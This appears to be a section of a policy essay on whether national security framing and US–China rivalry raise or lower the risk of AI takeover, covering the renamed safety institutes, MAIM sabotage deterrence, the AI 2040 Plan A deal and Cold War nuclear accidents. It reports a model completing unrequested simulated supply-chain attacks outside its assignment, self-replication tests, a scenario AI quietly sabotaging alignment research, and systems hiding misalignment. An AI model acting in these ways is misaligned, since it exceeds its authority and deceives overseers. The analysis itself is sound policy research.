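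**A national security framing directs attention to human enemies.** Counts of coded passages support this. Passages coded for militarization overlapped with those coded for adversaries 18 times and never with those coded for catastrophe. Passages about catastrophe overlapped with passages about control 41 times. Writers mostly discussed catastrophe separately from militarization. However, "control" can mean many things, and a document on military AI may leave out misalignment because that is another agency's job. The counts also can't show what governments did.

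Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Buzan and Wæver, who observed that nations and civilisations attract more lasting loyalty than humanity does, perhaps because they have a clear rival to define themselves against. Misaligned AI could in principle be such a rival for humanity, but it may be harder to see as one because it has no flag or territory and nobody has encountered it.

**Treating AI as a national security matter favours speed and secrecy.** If the country's survival depends on being first, long tests seem to help the enemy, and discussing a system's faults openly seems like a security breach. Futerman notes that once atomic energy had moved inside the American security establishment, officials pushed aside the scientists who wanted international control. Secrecy doesn't have to hurt research, though. A classified programme can fund alignment work and give its researchers better access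 to the systems, but it will have fewer outsiders to catch its mistakes.

**Less attention to misalignment makes takeover more likely.** This is plausible if attention improves safety work, and it matters most if careful work can succeed. But some measures against human enemies also help against AI. If a government makes companies protect their model weights (the files that contain a trained system) from China, the weights also become harder for terrorists to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that this protection may slow the spread of the most advanced models. They conclude that how officials describe the threat and what they do about it matter more than whether they aim to protect the nation or humanity. An official who counts loss of control among the threats to the nation can pursue alignment for nationalist reasons.

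The last premise is therefore the weakest. Treating AI as a national security matter probably leads officials to give misalignment a lower priority if they think only people cause danger, but has much less of this effect if they don't.

### Futerman's case against Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is the best-known call for treating superintelligence as a national security matter, and Futerman argued that the essay could help bring about the race Aschenbrenner predicted. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in it and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the risk that AI poses to humanity, and three described the race with China. Aschenbrenner wrote that he worried most about China or another adversary stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. Word counts are a crude measure,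 and Aschenbrenner gave alignment its own chapter, but the counts fit the theory's prediction about where a nationalist looks for danger.

Futerman's strongest argument concerns the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety. To build the lead, the government must persuade Congress and the public that the country's survival depends on speed, and then, to use it, that the country can safely slow down. Futerman doubts that officials could make this switch. They kept the Manhattan Project going after Germany had failed to build a bomb, and in the late 1950s they believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that didn't exist.

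He also suggested that superintelligence might cost so much that only an alarmed government would pay for it, in which case calmer politics would slow progress. This argument is now weaker, since private companies have paid for most of the advances so far.

On the forums where Futerman posted the piece, one reader agreed that Aschenbrenner had ignored the alternatives but thought his course was still more likely to be right than cooperation with China. Another objected that if macrosecuritization "failure" means that states don't deal with the threat, then failure is dangerous by definition. Futerman conceded that he had worded the point badly and that the definition was slippery, but maintained that national framing had caused the failures. That is a historical claim, and it depends on Sears's cases.

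The most practical objection came from a reader who thought American politics left few other options. The reader saw too much opposition to any sensible measure, and thought national security officials might have enough influence with Republicans to make a difference. Futerman replied that he too was pessimistic about cooperation under a second Trump administration, but that national framing had a poor record and would undermine existing governance efforts. The reader then asked what alternative remained if neither a pause nor an appeal to humanity was likely to succeed. The original piece partly answers this by saying that technical standards and tests of AI models can go ahead as ordinary politics, without anyone declaring an emergency.

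Appeals to humanity can also go wrong, because governments that claim to be saving the species could demand emergency powers, including mass surveillance to find forbidden research. In *Existential security*, a reply to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether such a policy would protect humanity or globalise power.

### Two institutes change their names

In 2025, two governments removed the word "safety" from the names of the bodies that examine advanced AI, which provides a rough test of the theory.

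Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, and its founding plan listed loss of control among the dangers it would test for. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. All the dangers it named come from people who misuse AI, as the theory predicts. Kyle nevertheless said the institute's work would not change.

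The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and was much smaller, with up to $10 million from Congress for 2024. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to resist foreign rules that would burden American companies. He did not list loss of control among the risks, and he mentioned hidden malicious behaviour only in adversaries' AI systems.

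| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stated priorities before | Misuse, harm to society, security of the systems, loss of control | Testing, guidelines and research on safety in general |
| Stated priorities after | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime | Weapons, cyberattacks, foreign systems, competitiveness |
| Published work before | Tests of biological, cyber and autonomous abilities | Joint tests with Britain, draft guidance on misuse |
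| Published work after | The same subjects, plus more on replication, control and alignment | Tests that included Chinese models |

Neither minister announced a new budget with the new name, so published research is better evidence of the change's effect than funding. In April 2025 the British institute released RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves to other computers and keep running without permission. Its research agenda that spring included both alignment and methods for controlling systems that might be misaligned. In July the institute launched the Alignment Project, which offered outside researchers £15 million.

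The institute was still studying misbehaviour in 2026. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports on the institute's pre-release tests of OpenAI's new model, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people install. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment, although nobody had asked for one. The figure for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%.

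The British government changed its public priorities, but its scientists did more work on misalignment than before. This counts against any simple claim that security language reduces concern about misalignment. However, Britain isn't competing to build superintelligence first, so its officials have no lead to protect. The American case fits the theory better, but a president who disliked regulation had taken office a few months earlier, and he might have wanted the change even without a rival in China. The American institute had also published little on loss of control before it was renamed. Neither case shows what a rise in hostility would do, because the United States and China were already rivals when both institutes had "safety" in their names.

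### What security agencies can add

The British test of Astra also illustrates the best argument for the national approach. Few outside researchers could get a company to hand over its most capable model before release with the safeguards off. A government body with security clearances can more credibly ask for that, and it can pass what it learns to the people who defend banks and power grids. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that getting one state to act is easier than starting a negotiation among many. Governments might work on a shared danger separately at first and later cooperate on whatever they can't solve alone, as they did with biological weapons.

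Security agencies also have their own reason to want AI that obeys. Every state wants to keep its monopoly on force, and an AI system that escapes its operators threatens that monopoly, whoever built it. An intelligence officer who would ignore an essay on misaligned goals might act immediately on a report that an American model had attacked a network without orders.

How much a national security approach helps depends on the form that misalignment takes. A system that breaks into computers looks like an intruder, and security agencies know how to deal with intruders. A system that quietly does poor work on alignment research, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027, looks like a mediocre researcher, and detecting it takes AI specialists. Gradually handing decisions over to machines doesn't look like an attack, and officials who think in terms of enemies may even encourage it because the enemy is doing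 the same.

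## Whether a shared AI danger would push rivals toward restraint

Officials who think in terms of enemies might come to see misaligned AI as one. If American and Chinese leaders both feared it more than each other, they might accept limits that neither would accept today. This hope rests on the common-enemy hypothesis, the claim that a shared danger makes rivals more likely to cooperate or hold back.

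The hypothesis covers three changes. People in rival countries may feel closer to each other. Their governments may ally and pool resources against the danger. Or each government may hold back by building weaker AI systems, or building them more slowly, than it otherwise would. Any of these can happen without the others. People can grow fonder of a rival country while the two armies keep racing, and allied governments that pool their chips may build dangerous AI sooner. Restraint requires neither friendship nor an alliance, and it does the most to keep a misaligned system from gaining access.

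Even if a shared AI danger would push rivals toward restraint, it doesn't follow that conflict protects against AI takeover. Two friendly states that feared misaligned AI could agree on limits at least as easily as two hostile ones. The shared danger might offset some of the harm from hostility, but a more hostile world would be safer only if hostility had a separate benefit, such as a credible threat to sabotage a reckless rival.

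### Whether people feel closer

The psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran the best-known experiment in 1954, at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. He and his colleagues brought in 22 boys of about eleven in two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and kept the groups apart for about a week. They then held a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The boys burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins, and shared meals and films did nothing to calm them. The staff then created problems that neither group could solve alone. They cut off the camp's water and blamed vandals, and they pretended that a truck wouldn't start, so that the boys had to pull it with a rope. After the tournament, about 6% of the Rattlers' friendship choices and 8% of the Eagles' went to boys in the other group. After the joint tasks, those shares were 36% and 23%.

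A broken water supply is more a shared problem than an enemy. Sherif had tried a real opponent in a 1949 study, where he formed a joint softball team from two hostile groups of boys to play outsiders. The boys became friendlier, but he thought the method only moved the hostility to a larger scale.

Two groups at one camp are also very little data, and an earlier attempt had failed. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), Gina Perry reconstructs a 1953 study in New York state in which the boys made friends before the staff divided them. The staff played tricks to make each group blame the other, but the boys suspected the adults and stayed on good terms. Sherif stopped the study before its planned ending, a forest fire that everyone would have to fight together.

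Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray studied something closer to AI in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020), which reports six studies with 3,312 participants. People who worried more about robot workers worried less about human outsiders. To test whether this was more than a correlation, the researchers drew some participants' attention to the growing robot workforce. Those participants showed less prejudice than others and were more willing to accept members of other groups as leaders or relatives. In a simulated economy, they also set more equal wages for their own group and others. The last two studies suggested that this happened because thinking about robots strengthened people's sense that all humans belong together.

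The robots in these studies compete for jobs and don't threaten anyone's survival. Another 2020 paper on the same threat, by Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz, points the opposite way. It found that people who saw automation as a threat to employment tended to view immigrants more negatively. A change in public feeling would affect AI development only if it reached the few officials and executives who decide how fast to build.

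### Whether states ally

The usual historical example is the alliance of the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States from 1941 to 1945. The Soviet Union had signed a pact with Germany in 1939 and invaded Poland and Finland, and by 1940 an alliance with it looked very unlikely. On 22 June 1941, the day Germany attacked, Winston Churchill promised the Soviets British help. The United States eventually sent them about $11 billion in supplies.

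Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, draws on this history in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact about AI, as Allied staffs were about the war. They wouldn't need to trust each other much, since the Allies cooperated even while the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project.

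The alliance against Hitler is an imperfect guide to AI. Stalin joined only after Germany attacked, having dismissed warnings, including one from Churchill. The alliance also broke down soon after its enemy was defeated. The United States cut back supplies to the Soviet Union within days of Germany's surrender, and by 1948 Soviet forces were blockading West Berlin. An agreement on AI might weaken in the same way if researchers announced, rightly or wrongly, that they had solved alignment. Above all, the allies responded to Germany by building weapons as fast as they could, including the atomic bomb, whereas an alliance against misaligned AI would have to stop its members from building something they want.

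Kris De Jaegher's *Common-Enemy Effects* (2021) reviews economists' work on when a common danger produces cooperation. In a 2016 model, he and Britta Hoyer found that a worse danger can either increase or reduce cooperation. Two villages on a river illustrate why. In a mild flood, one village's levee protects both, so each hopes the other will build it. In a severe flood, both need levees to keep the water out. A village that expects its neighbour to build will then build too, because otherwise it would flood. But a village that expects its neighbour to do nothing won't build either, because its levee alone would fail. A severe danger therefore makes both full cooperation and complete neglect more stable. The outcome depends on what each side expects of the other, and hostile states tend not to expect cooperation.

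### Two alien fleets

President Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced a threat from outer space. Suppose astronomers in several countries detected an alien fleet that would arrive in twenty years to conquer the earth, and anyone with a good telescope could confirm it. American and Chinese officials would argue about who should pay and who should command, but nearly all of them would prefer a joint defence to two separate ones.

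Now suppose the same fleet sends Beijing a secret message offering advanced weapons and half the planet in return for landing sites. Chinese officials suspect a trick, but they also suspect that Washington has received the same offer. If Washington accepts and Beijing refuses, China loses everything at once. Each government may therefore accept, even though both would prefer that neither did. Stalin made a similar bargain in 1939, when he agreed with Hitler to divide Poland, and Hitler attacked him less than two years later.

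Misaligned AI resembles the second fleet more than the first, even if no AI system makes an offer. The owner of an advanced AI can expect it to bring power over rivals, and that prospect appears before the danger does. The table compares the cases on five conditions that the common-enemy argument depends on.

| Condition | Approaching fleet | Fleet that courts one side | Misaligned AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
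| Both sides see the danger | Yes | Yes, but with an opportunity | Unevenly |
| They see it in time to act | Yes, by twenty years | Only if the offer comes to light | Unclear |
| Neither hopes to use it against the other | Yes | No | No |
| Each can check the other's restraint | Little to check | Hardly | For large projects, probably |
| Shared safety outweighs relative position | Mostly | No | Disputed |

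Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe that time favours them. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face could change their minds, as could direct talks such as the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026. But officials could also see such an attack as ordinary hacking, or as proof that American companies are careless. Leaders can easily dismiss a rival's warnings as a trick to slow them down, roughly as Stalin dismissed Churchill's warnings of a German invasion.

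Timing is a harder problem because a capable misaligned system would have reason to hide its misalignment until it could act on it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his team had run about 100 war games, in which people play governments and companies during an AI crisis. In a good number of them, though not most, the United States and China agreed to a radical shutdown, but usually too late, for example after a superintelligent AI had already gone rogue. The games are weak evidence about governments because they show what people can imagine doing under pressure, and the organisers already expected superintelligence to be dangerous. They do suggest that rivals would need to agree while people can still switch the systems off.

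AI doesn't meet the condition that neither side hopes to use the danger against the other, because the most dangerous systems also promise the greatest military advantage. Rivals could get around this by banning systems above some level of ability while still allowing weaker ones in war, much as the great powers kept their nuclear weapons when they gave up biological ones. That works only if the permitted systems can't easily be turned into the forbidden ones.

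Verification works better for some kinds of AI than for others. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) describes workable methods for many international agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. Checking a drone's onboard computer, for example, would mean letting a rival open up the drone, which no army wants. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) describes the general difficulty that an inspection must reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it helps the other side in a war. Kokotajlo points out another problem, which is that if China doesn't know where all its smuggled chips are, it can't prove that it is holding back even when it is.

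A country may reject a deal that would make both sides safer because it fears losing ground to its rival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty and acknowledges that it would give up America's technological lead, could leak sensitive information and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argues that this is still better than a race. A president who thinks the danger is small would see mainly the drawbacks. Rivals agree more easily on steps that do not change their relative strength, as when American officials let the Soviet Union learn about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

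### Racing as a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the race to superintelligence should lead a state to want restraint, whereas some other writers think fear of defeat makes restraint impossible. Those who favour racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and draw three consequences.

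Rivals would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it was finished. Only a very sudden leap in AI ability could overwhelm every other military, and a sudden leap leaves the least time to learn how to control the AI. The few people who commanded such a system could also overpower their own country's institutions. Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem, because a rival with spies inside the project would keep pace, and a rival that couldn't get spies in would have a stronger reason to attack.

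Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, the kind of game Fudenberg and Koh found between two firms facing a moderate hazard. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. The numbers below are Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs to one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
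| State races | 2 | 1 |

Racing while the rival holds back is worth only 2 because of war, loss of control and the threat to the state's own institutions. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better when q exceeds one ninth, about 11%. Katzke and Futerman therefore think inspections could be far from perfect, as long as they convince each side that the other is somewhat likely to comply.

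That low threshold depends on the payoffs, which hostility could change. A government that wants to dominate its rival values winning alone more highly, and one that expects brutal treatment from its rival sees being left behind as much worse.

| Payoffs | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|
| As Katzke and Futerman set them | 11% |
| Racing alone worth 8 | 33% |
| Holding back alone worth −20 | 72% |
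| Both changes | 91% |
| Racing alone worth more than 10 | No level is enough |

In the last row the game has become a prisoner's dilemma, and only a change in the payoffs could prevent a race. Katzke and Futerman rule this case out by assuming that states seek security above all. But Stalin wanted territory as well as security in 1939, and it is hard for a state to know in advance which kind of government it faces.

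They give their own example of a state that wants only to survive but still races. Suppose American officials think superintelligence would escape their control with a probability of 10%. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider just as bad as losing control themselves. They would then prefer to build it. Inspections that cut the chance of China building it below 10% would reverse the choice, even if the officials grew no more worried about misalignment.

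Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such inspections for superintelligence, though not for AI in general. They draw on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones and when the technology isn't integrated into the rest of society. Ordinary AI meets neither condition. But a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet because nobody has built it. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their argument weakens if developers learn to train such systems on fewer chips or across many sites.

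### Restraint through threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a route to restraint that doesn't require rivals to share a fear of misaligned AI. They expect that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it reach superintelligence alone. According to Delaney's summary, the methods range from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on computers and power supplies. Because each state expects sabotage, none tries to pull far ahead. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

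MAIM is the clearest case in which hostility might make a takeover less likely, since friendly states don't threaten each other's data centres. But each state must be willing to carry out its threat. Suppose a strike has a 50% chance of stopping a project that would otherwise succeed and a 20% chance of starting a major war. The strike is worthwhile only if the state thinks the war would be less than 2.5 times as bad as the rival's superintelligence. A government with doubts about superintelligence wouldn't take that risk, and its rival might guess that it wouldn't.

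Critics focus on whether the threat would work. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, argued in 2025 that the nuclear analogy is weak. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would have to strike a rival in peacetime, before that rival had attacked anyone. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis notes that any plan to halt AI by force assumes other states can recognise some level of progress and interrupt it before anyone builds a system smarter than humans. A fast takeoff might leave them no time to do either.

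Wildeford and Delaney make a similar comparison in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argue that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while progress toward superintelligence is hard to judge from abroad, and that sabotage might only delay it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead into permanent dominance. On that view, governments will threaten sabotage anyway and can only choose whether to make the threats more stable. This is a good reason to agree on warnings and signals in advance, but it doesn't show that the threats would succeed.

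Even successful deterrence protects against misalignment in some projects more than in others. A state that fears conquest has a reason to sabotage the leading AI project but little reason to sabotage a careless one that is a year behind, although the careless project could also produce a system nobody can control. Threats of sabotage also give developers a reason to hide and scatter their computers, which would make outside inspection harder. A cyberattack on a data centre could disable the monitoring that keeps a misaligned system contained.

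### A worked story of a deal

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which a successful deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's writing, describes how the deal between the US and China begins. In the late 2020s, a series of alarming incidents convinces an American president that AI is out of control, but advisers warn that China would overtake the US if the US slowed down alone. The president proposes joint rules, and China accepts. Each government assumes the other will cheat if it can, so they begin by tracking AI chips. Both countries send inspectors to the few companies that design and make advanced chips. Inspectors find existing chips through customer records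 or the power that large data centres consume, and the writers estimate that they could locate 98.5% of them. The located chips all go to licensed data centres, which both sides audit using monitoring equipment that would take a year or two to develop.

Kokotajlo lists four principles for the deal. The countries would forbid AI systems from rapidly improving themselves, publish how they train their models, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep progress reversible. To keep progress reversible, America might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's territory. A state that broke the deal would lose the computers it had gained since signing.

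In the mid-2030s, development stops at systems about as able as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment while guards and other AI systems watch them. The writers calculate that a secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to become dangerous, so they want the work finished within a decade or two, before cheating, cheaper technology or politics can undo the agreement.

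Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that data centres built to be easy to destroy might invite an attack. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive a first strike, whereas these data centres would be valuable targets that a rival could easily destroy, and a false alarm could tempt either side to act before it lost them. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence to private companies. Inspectors would also have to judge whether a gap in the chip records was a clerical error or a sign of a hidden programme, and hostile governments would tend to assume a hidden programme.

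In the ending Alexander describes, governments around 2040 give AI systems that they judge fully aligned the final say over nuclear weapons, so that no human can start a war. If that judgment were wrong, the agreement itself would have given a misaligned AI the access it needed. The writers estimate a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he considers better than any alternative.

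Fear of misaligned AI is only one reason the two countries in this story agree to a deal. China is losing the race, so it gains from an enforced tie, while America gives up its lead in research methods but keeps its advantage in computing power. Kokotajlo thinks Beijing might accept the deal for these reasons even if its leaders never worried about losing control of AI. If China caught up on its own, that motive would weaken, and the deal would depend much more on Chinese leaders fearing AI, which he doubts they do.

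## What Cold War nuclear weapons safety shows about rivalry

Plan A would ask two governments to make a technology safer together while each expected the other to cheat. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar tension for four decades, when they threatened each other with nuclear weapons and each had to keep its own from exploding by accident. Historians have obtained many of the American accident reports, so this is the best-documented case of rivals handling a technology that could ruin them both. Most Soviet records remain closed, so the evidence is largely American.

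### Always and never

A nuclear state wants a weapon that always explodes when its leaders give the order and never explodes otherwise. The historian Wellerstein (2013) explains in *The final switch* that these two demands, known as the always/never dilemma, can conflict. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bomb can fire only if four switches in a row all close. If each switch has a 1% chance of closing by mistake in a crash, and the switches fail independently, the chance that all four close is one in a hundred million. But if each also has a 1% chance of sticking open when the crew wants to fire, about 4% of the bombs will be duds. Removing switches would reduce the number of duds but make an accidental explosion more likely.

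A government that fears a surprise attack cares more about "always". Until the late 1950s, crews kept a bomb's nuclear core apart from its explosives and inserted it only before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. Sealed-pit weapons had the core permanently inside, which removed this step and its protection. Documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) show that the armed forces wanted these weapons because the Joint Chiefs of Staff required part of the bomber force to stand fully armed, ready to carry out war plans at once. The Joint Chiefs called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero".

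Weapons engineers were less confident. A 1959 study at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, concluded that keeping weapons ready for use made absolute safety impossible and that designers could only "play the percentages". Its probable author, the physicist Carl Carlson, had to collect accident data from reluctant armed services. Rivalry also gave him arguments for more safety. He warned that an accident could turn the public against keeping weapons ready, and that officials might mistake an accident for the start of a war.

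### Goldsboro, Thule and Damascus

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of almost four megatons. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled the lanyards that the crew could use to remove the bombs' safety pins from the cockpit. One bomb then behaved as if the crew had dropped it on a target. Its generator supplied power, its pressure switches and timer ran, its parachute opened, and when it hit the ground it sent the firing signal. It did not explode because a switch that the crew controlled from the cockpit was still set to "safe".

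The other bomb fell without a parachute. The impact turned its arming switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts that the switch needed to work.

A Sandia engineer in a film about the accident remarked that some people could say the bomb had worked exactly as designed. But the same kind of switch had operated by mistake in more than thirty other incidents. Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in a memo that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne-alert role" (Los Angeles Times, *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes*, 2013). KVPR (2013) dates the memo to 1969. The combined risk in the invented example was tiny because the switches failed independently, but at Goldsboro a single event defeated several safeguards at once.

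Safety and readiness didn't always conflict. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, had complained in 1959 that the lanyards were awkward to use. The investigators wanted to remove the lanyards because the lanyards had pulled out the pins. The Air Force had already begun replacing them when the bomber crashed.

Rivalry with the Soviet Union led the Pentagon to keep armed B-52s flying around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. This practice, called airborne alert, continued for seven years after Goldsboro, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a refuelling aircraft over Palomares, Spain. Conventional explosives in some of its bombs went off and spread plutonium over the area, and another bomb lay in the Mediterranean for months. In January 1968 a fire broke out in the cabin of a B-52 near Thule, an American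 base in Greenland. The bomber crashed on the sea ice, killing one of the crew, and its four bombs broke up. The United States ended airborne alert the next day, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*.

The bomber was near Thule because the Air Force kept a B-52 over the base's missile-warning radar around the clock. If the radar went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether the Soviets had attacked it. The political scientist Scott Sagan later pointed out that this backup could have made an accident look like a Soviet attack. If the bomber had crashed into the radar station and a bomb had exploded, headquarters would have lost the radar and the only crew watching it at the same moment.

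Rivalry contributed less directly to the accident near Damascus, Arkansas. On 18 September 1980 a technician working on a Titan II missile dropped a heavy socket, which fell down the silo and pierced a fuel tank. Early the next morning the leaking fuel exploded, killing an airman and throwing the missile's nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead didn't detonate. The tank was full because the Air Force wanted to be able to launch within about a minute. Crews of the earlier Titan I had to load liquid oxygen before launching.

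In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts named four weapons that needed urgent attention, including the B53, the bomb version of the Titan's warhead. They could not calculate how unsafe some weapons were in a fire or a crash. Senior officials decided they could order more studies and improve the arsenal gradually because no weapon had detonated by accident. The Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, a year before the Damascus accident.

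### Safeguards that hostile states adopted

The bombs at Palomares and Thule caused no nuclear explosion partly because their designers had made them one-point safe. In an implosion weapon, the explosives around the core must go off almost simultaneously to compress it. A one-point-safe weapon produces practically no nuclear yield if a fire or an impact sets off the explosives at a single point. American scientists worked on one-point safety even during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, using small secret experiments. One-point safety wouldn't have helped at Goldsboro, where the danger was that the bomb would fire in the normal way.

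Permissive action links (PALs) guard against a different danger, the unauthorized use of a weapon. A PAL is a lock that the crew can open only with a code from higher command. The rivalry had created this danger, because the United States had placed thousands of weapons in Europe to hold off a Soviet invasion, some of them on the aircraft of allied countries. Members of Congress who visited the bases in 1960 were alarmed at how few Americans guarded the weapons. President Kennedy ordered PALs for weapons in Europe in June 1962.

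Rivalry also delayed the use of coded locks on other nuclear weapons. The commanders of the bombers and long-range missiles feared that an attack might kill the people who held the codes and leave the weapons locked. Those bombers and missiles did not get coded controls until the 1970s, and missile submarines did not get them until the 1990s. Blair (2014), a former missile launch officer, writes that successive presidents gave generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. He had earlier claimed that the Minuteman missile force set its unlock codes to eight zeros until 1977 so that the locks could not slow a launch. The Air Force denied this.

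Soviet leaders were just as afraid of a surprise attack but refused to delegate launch authority because they were unwilling to give officers that much power. Instead, they dug deep command bunkers and built the "dead hand", a system that automated retaliation. Both governments faced the same problem because of their hostility, but domestic politics led them to different solutions. Neither solution was entirely reassuring, and both countries came to rely on launching at the first warning of an attack.

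Two agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. During the crisis, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline, which they first used in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout had frightened the public, and each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. The treaty left out underground tests because the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three.

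These measures show that enemies can agree on safety soon after nearly going to war, but neither side had to give up much. The hotline revealed no secrets, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. Neither government reduced its readiness to fight, even though that readiness had caused much of the danger.

### Sagan's test of two theories

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) used this history to test two theories about dangerous organisations. High-reliability theorists think that organisations can prevent serious accidents if their leaders put safety first, provide backups, train people constantly and learn from mistakes. They often cite American aircraft carriers as an example. According to the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal-accident theory, serious accidents are rare but inevitable in some systems, because the parts interact in ways that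 nobody foresees and a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

American nuclear command was a hard case for Perrow's theory because its leaders had strong reasons to avoid an accident, its staff were disciplined, and it had plenty of money. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, Sagan calls the United States a tough test of his ideas and argues that problems found there are likely to be worse elsewhere.

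He found many such problems in the records of the Cuban crisis.

- On 25 October a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence. The alarm went off wrongly at an air base in Wisconsin, where it meant that war had begun, and pilots ran to their aircraft. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The intruder was a bear.
- On 26 October an air base in California test-launched a long-range missile on schedule, although other missiles at the same base were being armed for war.
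- On 27 October a U-2 spy plane on a routine mission strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles went up to protect it.
- On 28 October radar operators reported a missile launch from Cuba. Someone had inserted a test tape simulating an attack just as a satellite came into view.

These incidents varied in seriousness and came mostly from routines that nobody had thought to change in a crisis. Robertson (2004), reviewing the book for a military health journal, wrote that the bear nearly caused an American nuclear strike on Cuba. This exaggerates the danger, because the pilots in Wisconsin flew interceptors, which were meant to shoot down Soviet bombers.

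Sagan's 1995 conference paper *Limits of safety* gives three reasons why safety in such organisations is limited. Complex systems can contain hidden flaws that defeat several backups at once, failures spread quickly, and organisations learn little from accidents because people protect their own units. The watch over Thule fits the first reason, and the armed services' reluctance to give Carlson their data fits the third. In its own assessment after the Cuban crisis, the Defense Department praised the armed forces' "exemplary degree of professional competence and skill".

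High-reliability theorists also have evidence for their view. Bombers flew about 20 million miles on alert around the time of the crisis without a crash, and somebody stopped every false alarm in time. A near miss can mean the safeguards worked, though Sagan thought individual good sense and luck deserved more of the credit. Normal-accident theory is also hard to refute, because its supporters can explain any safe period by saying the accident hasn't happened yet.

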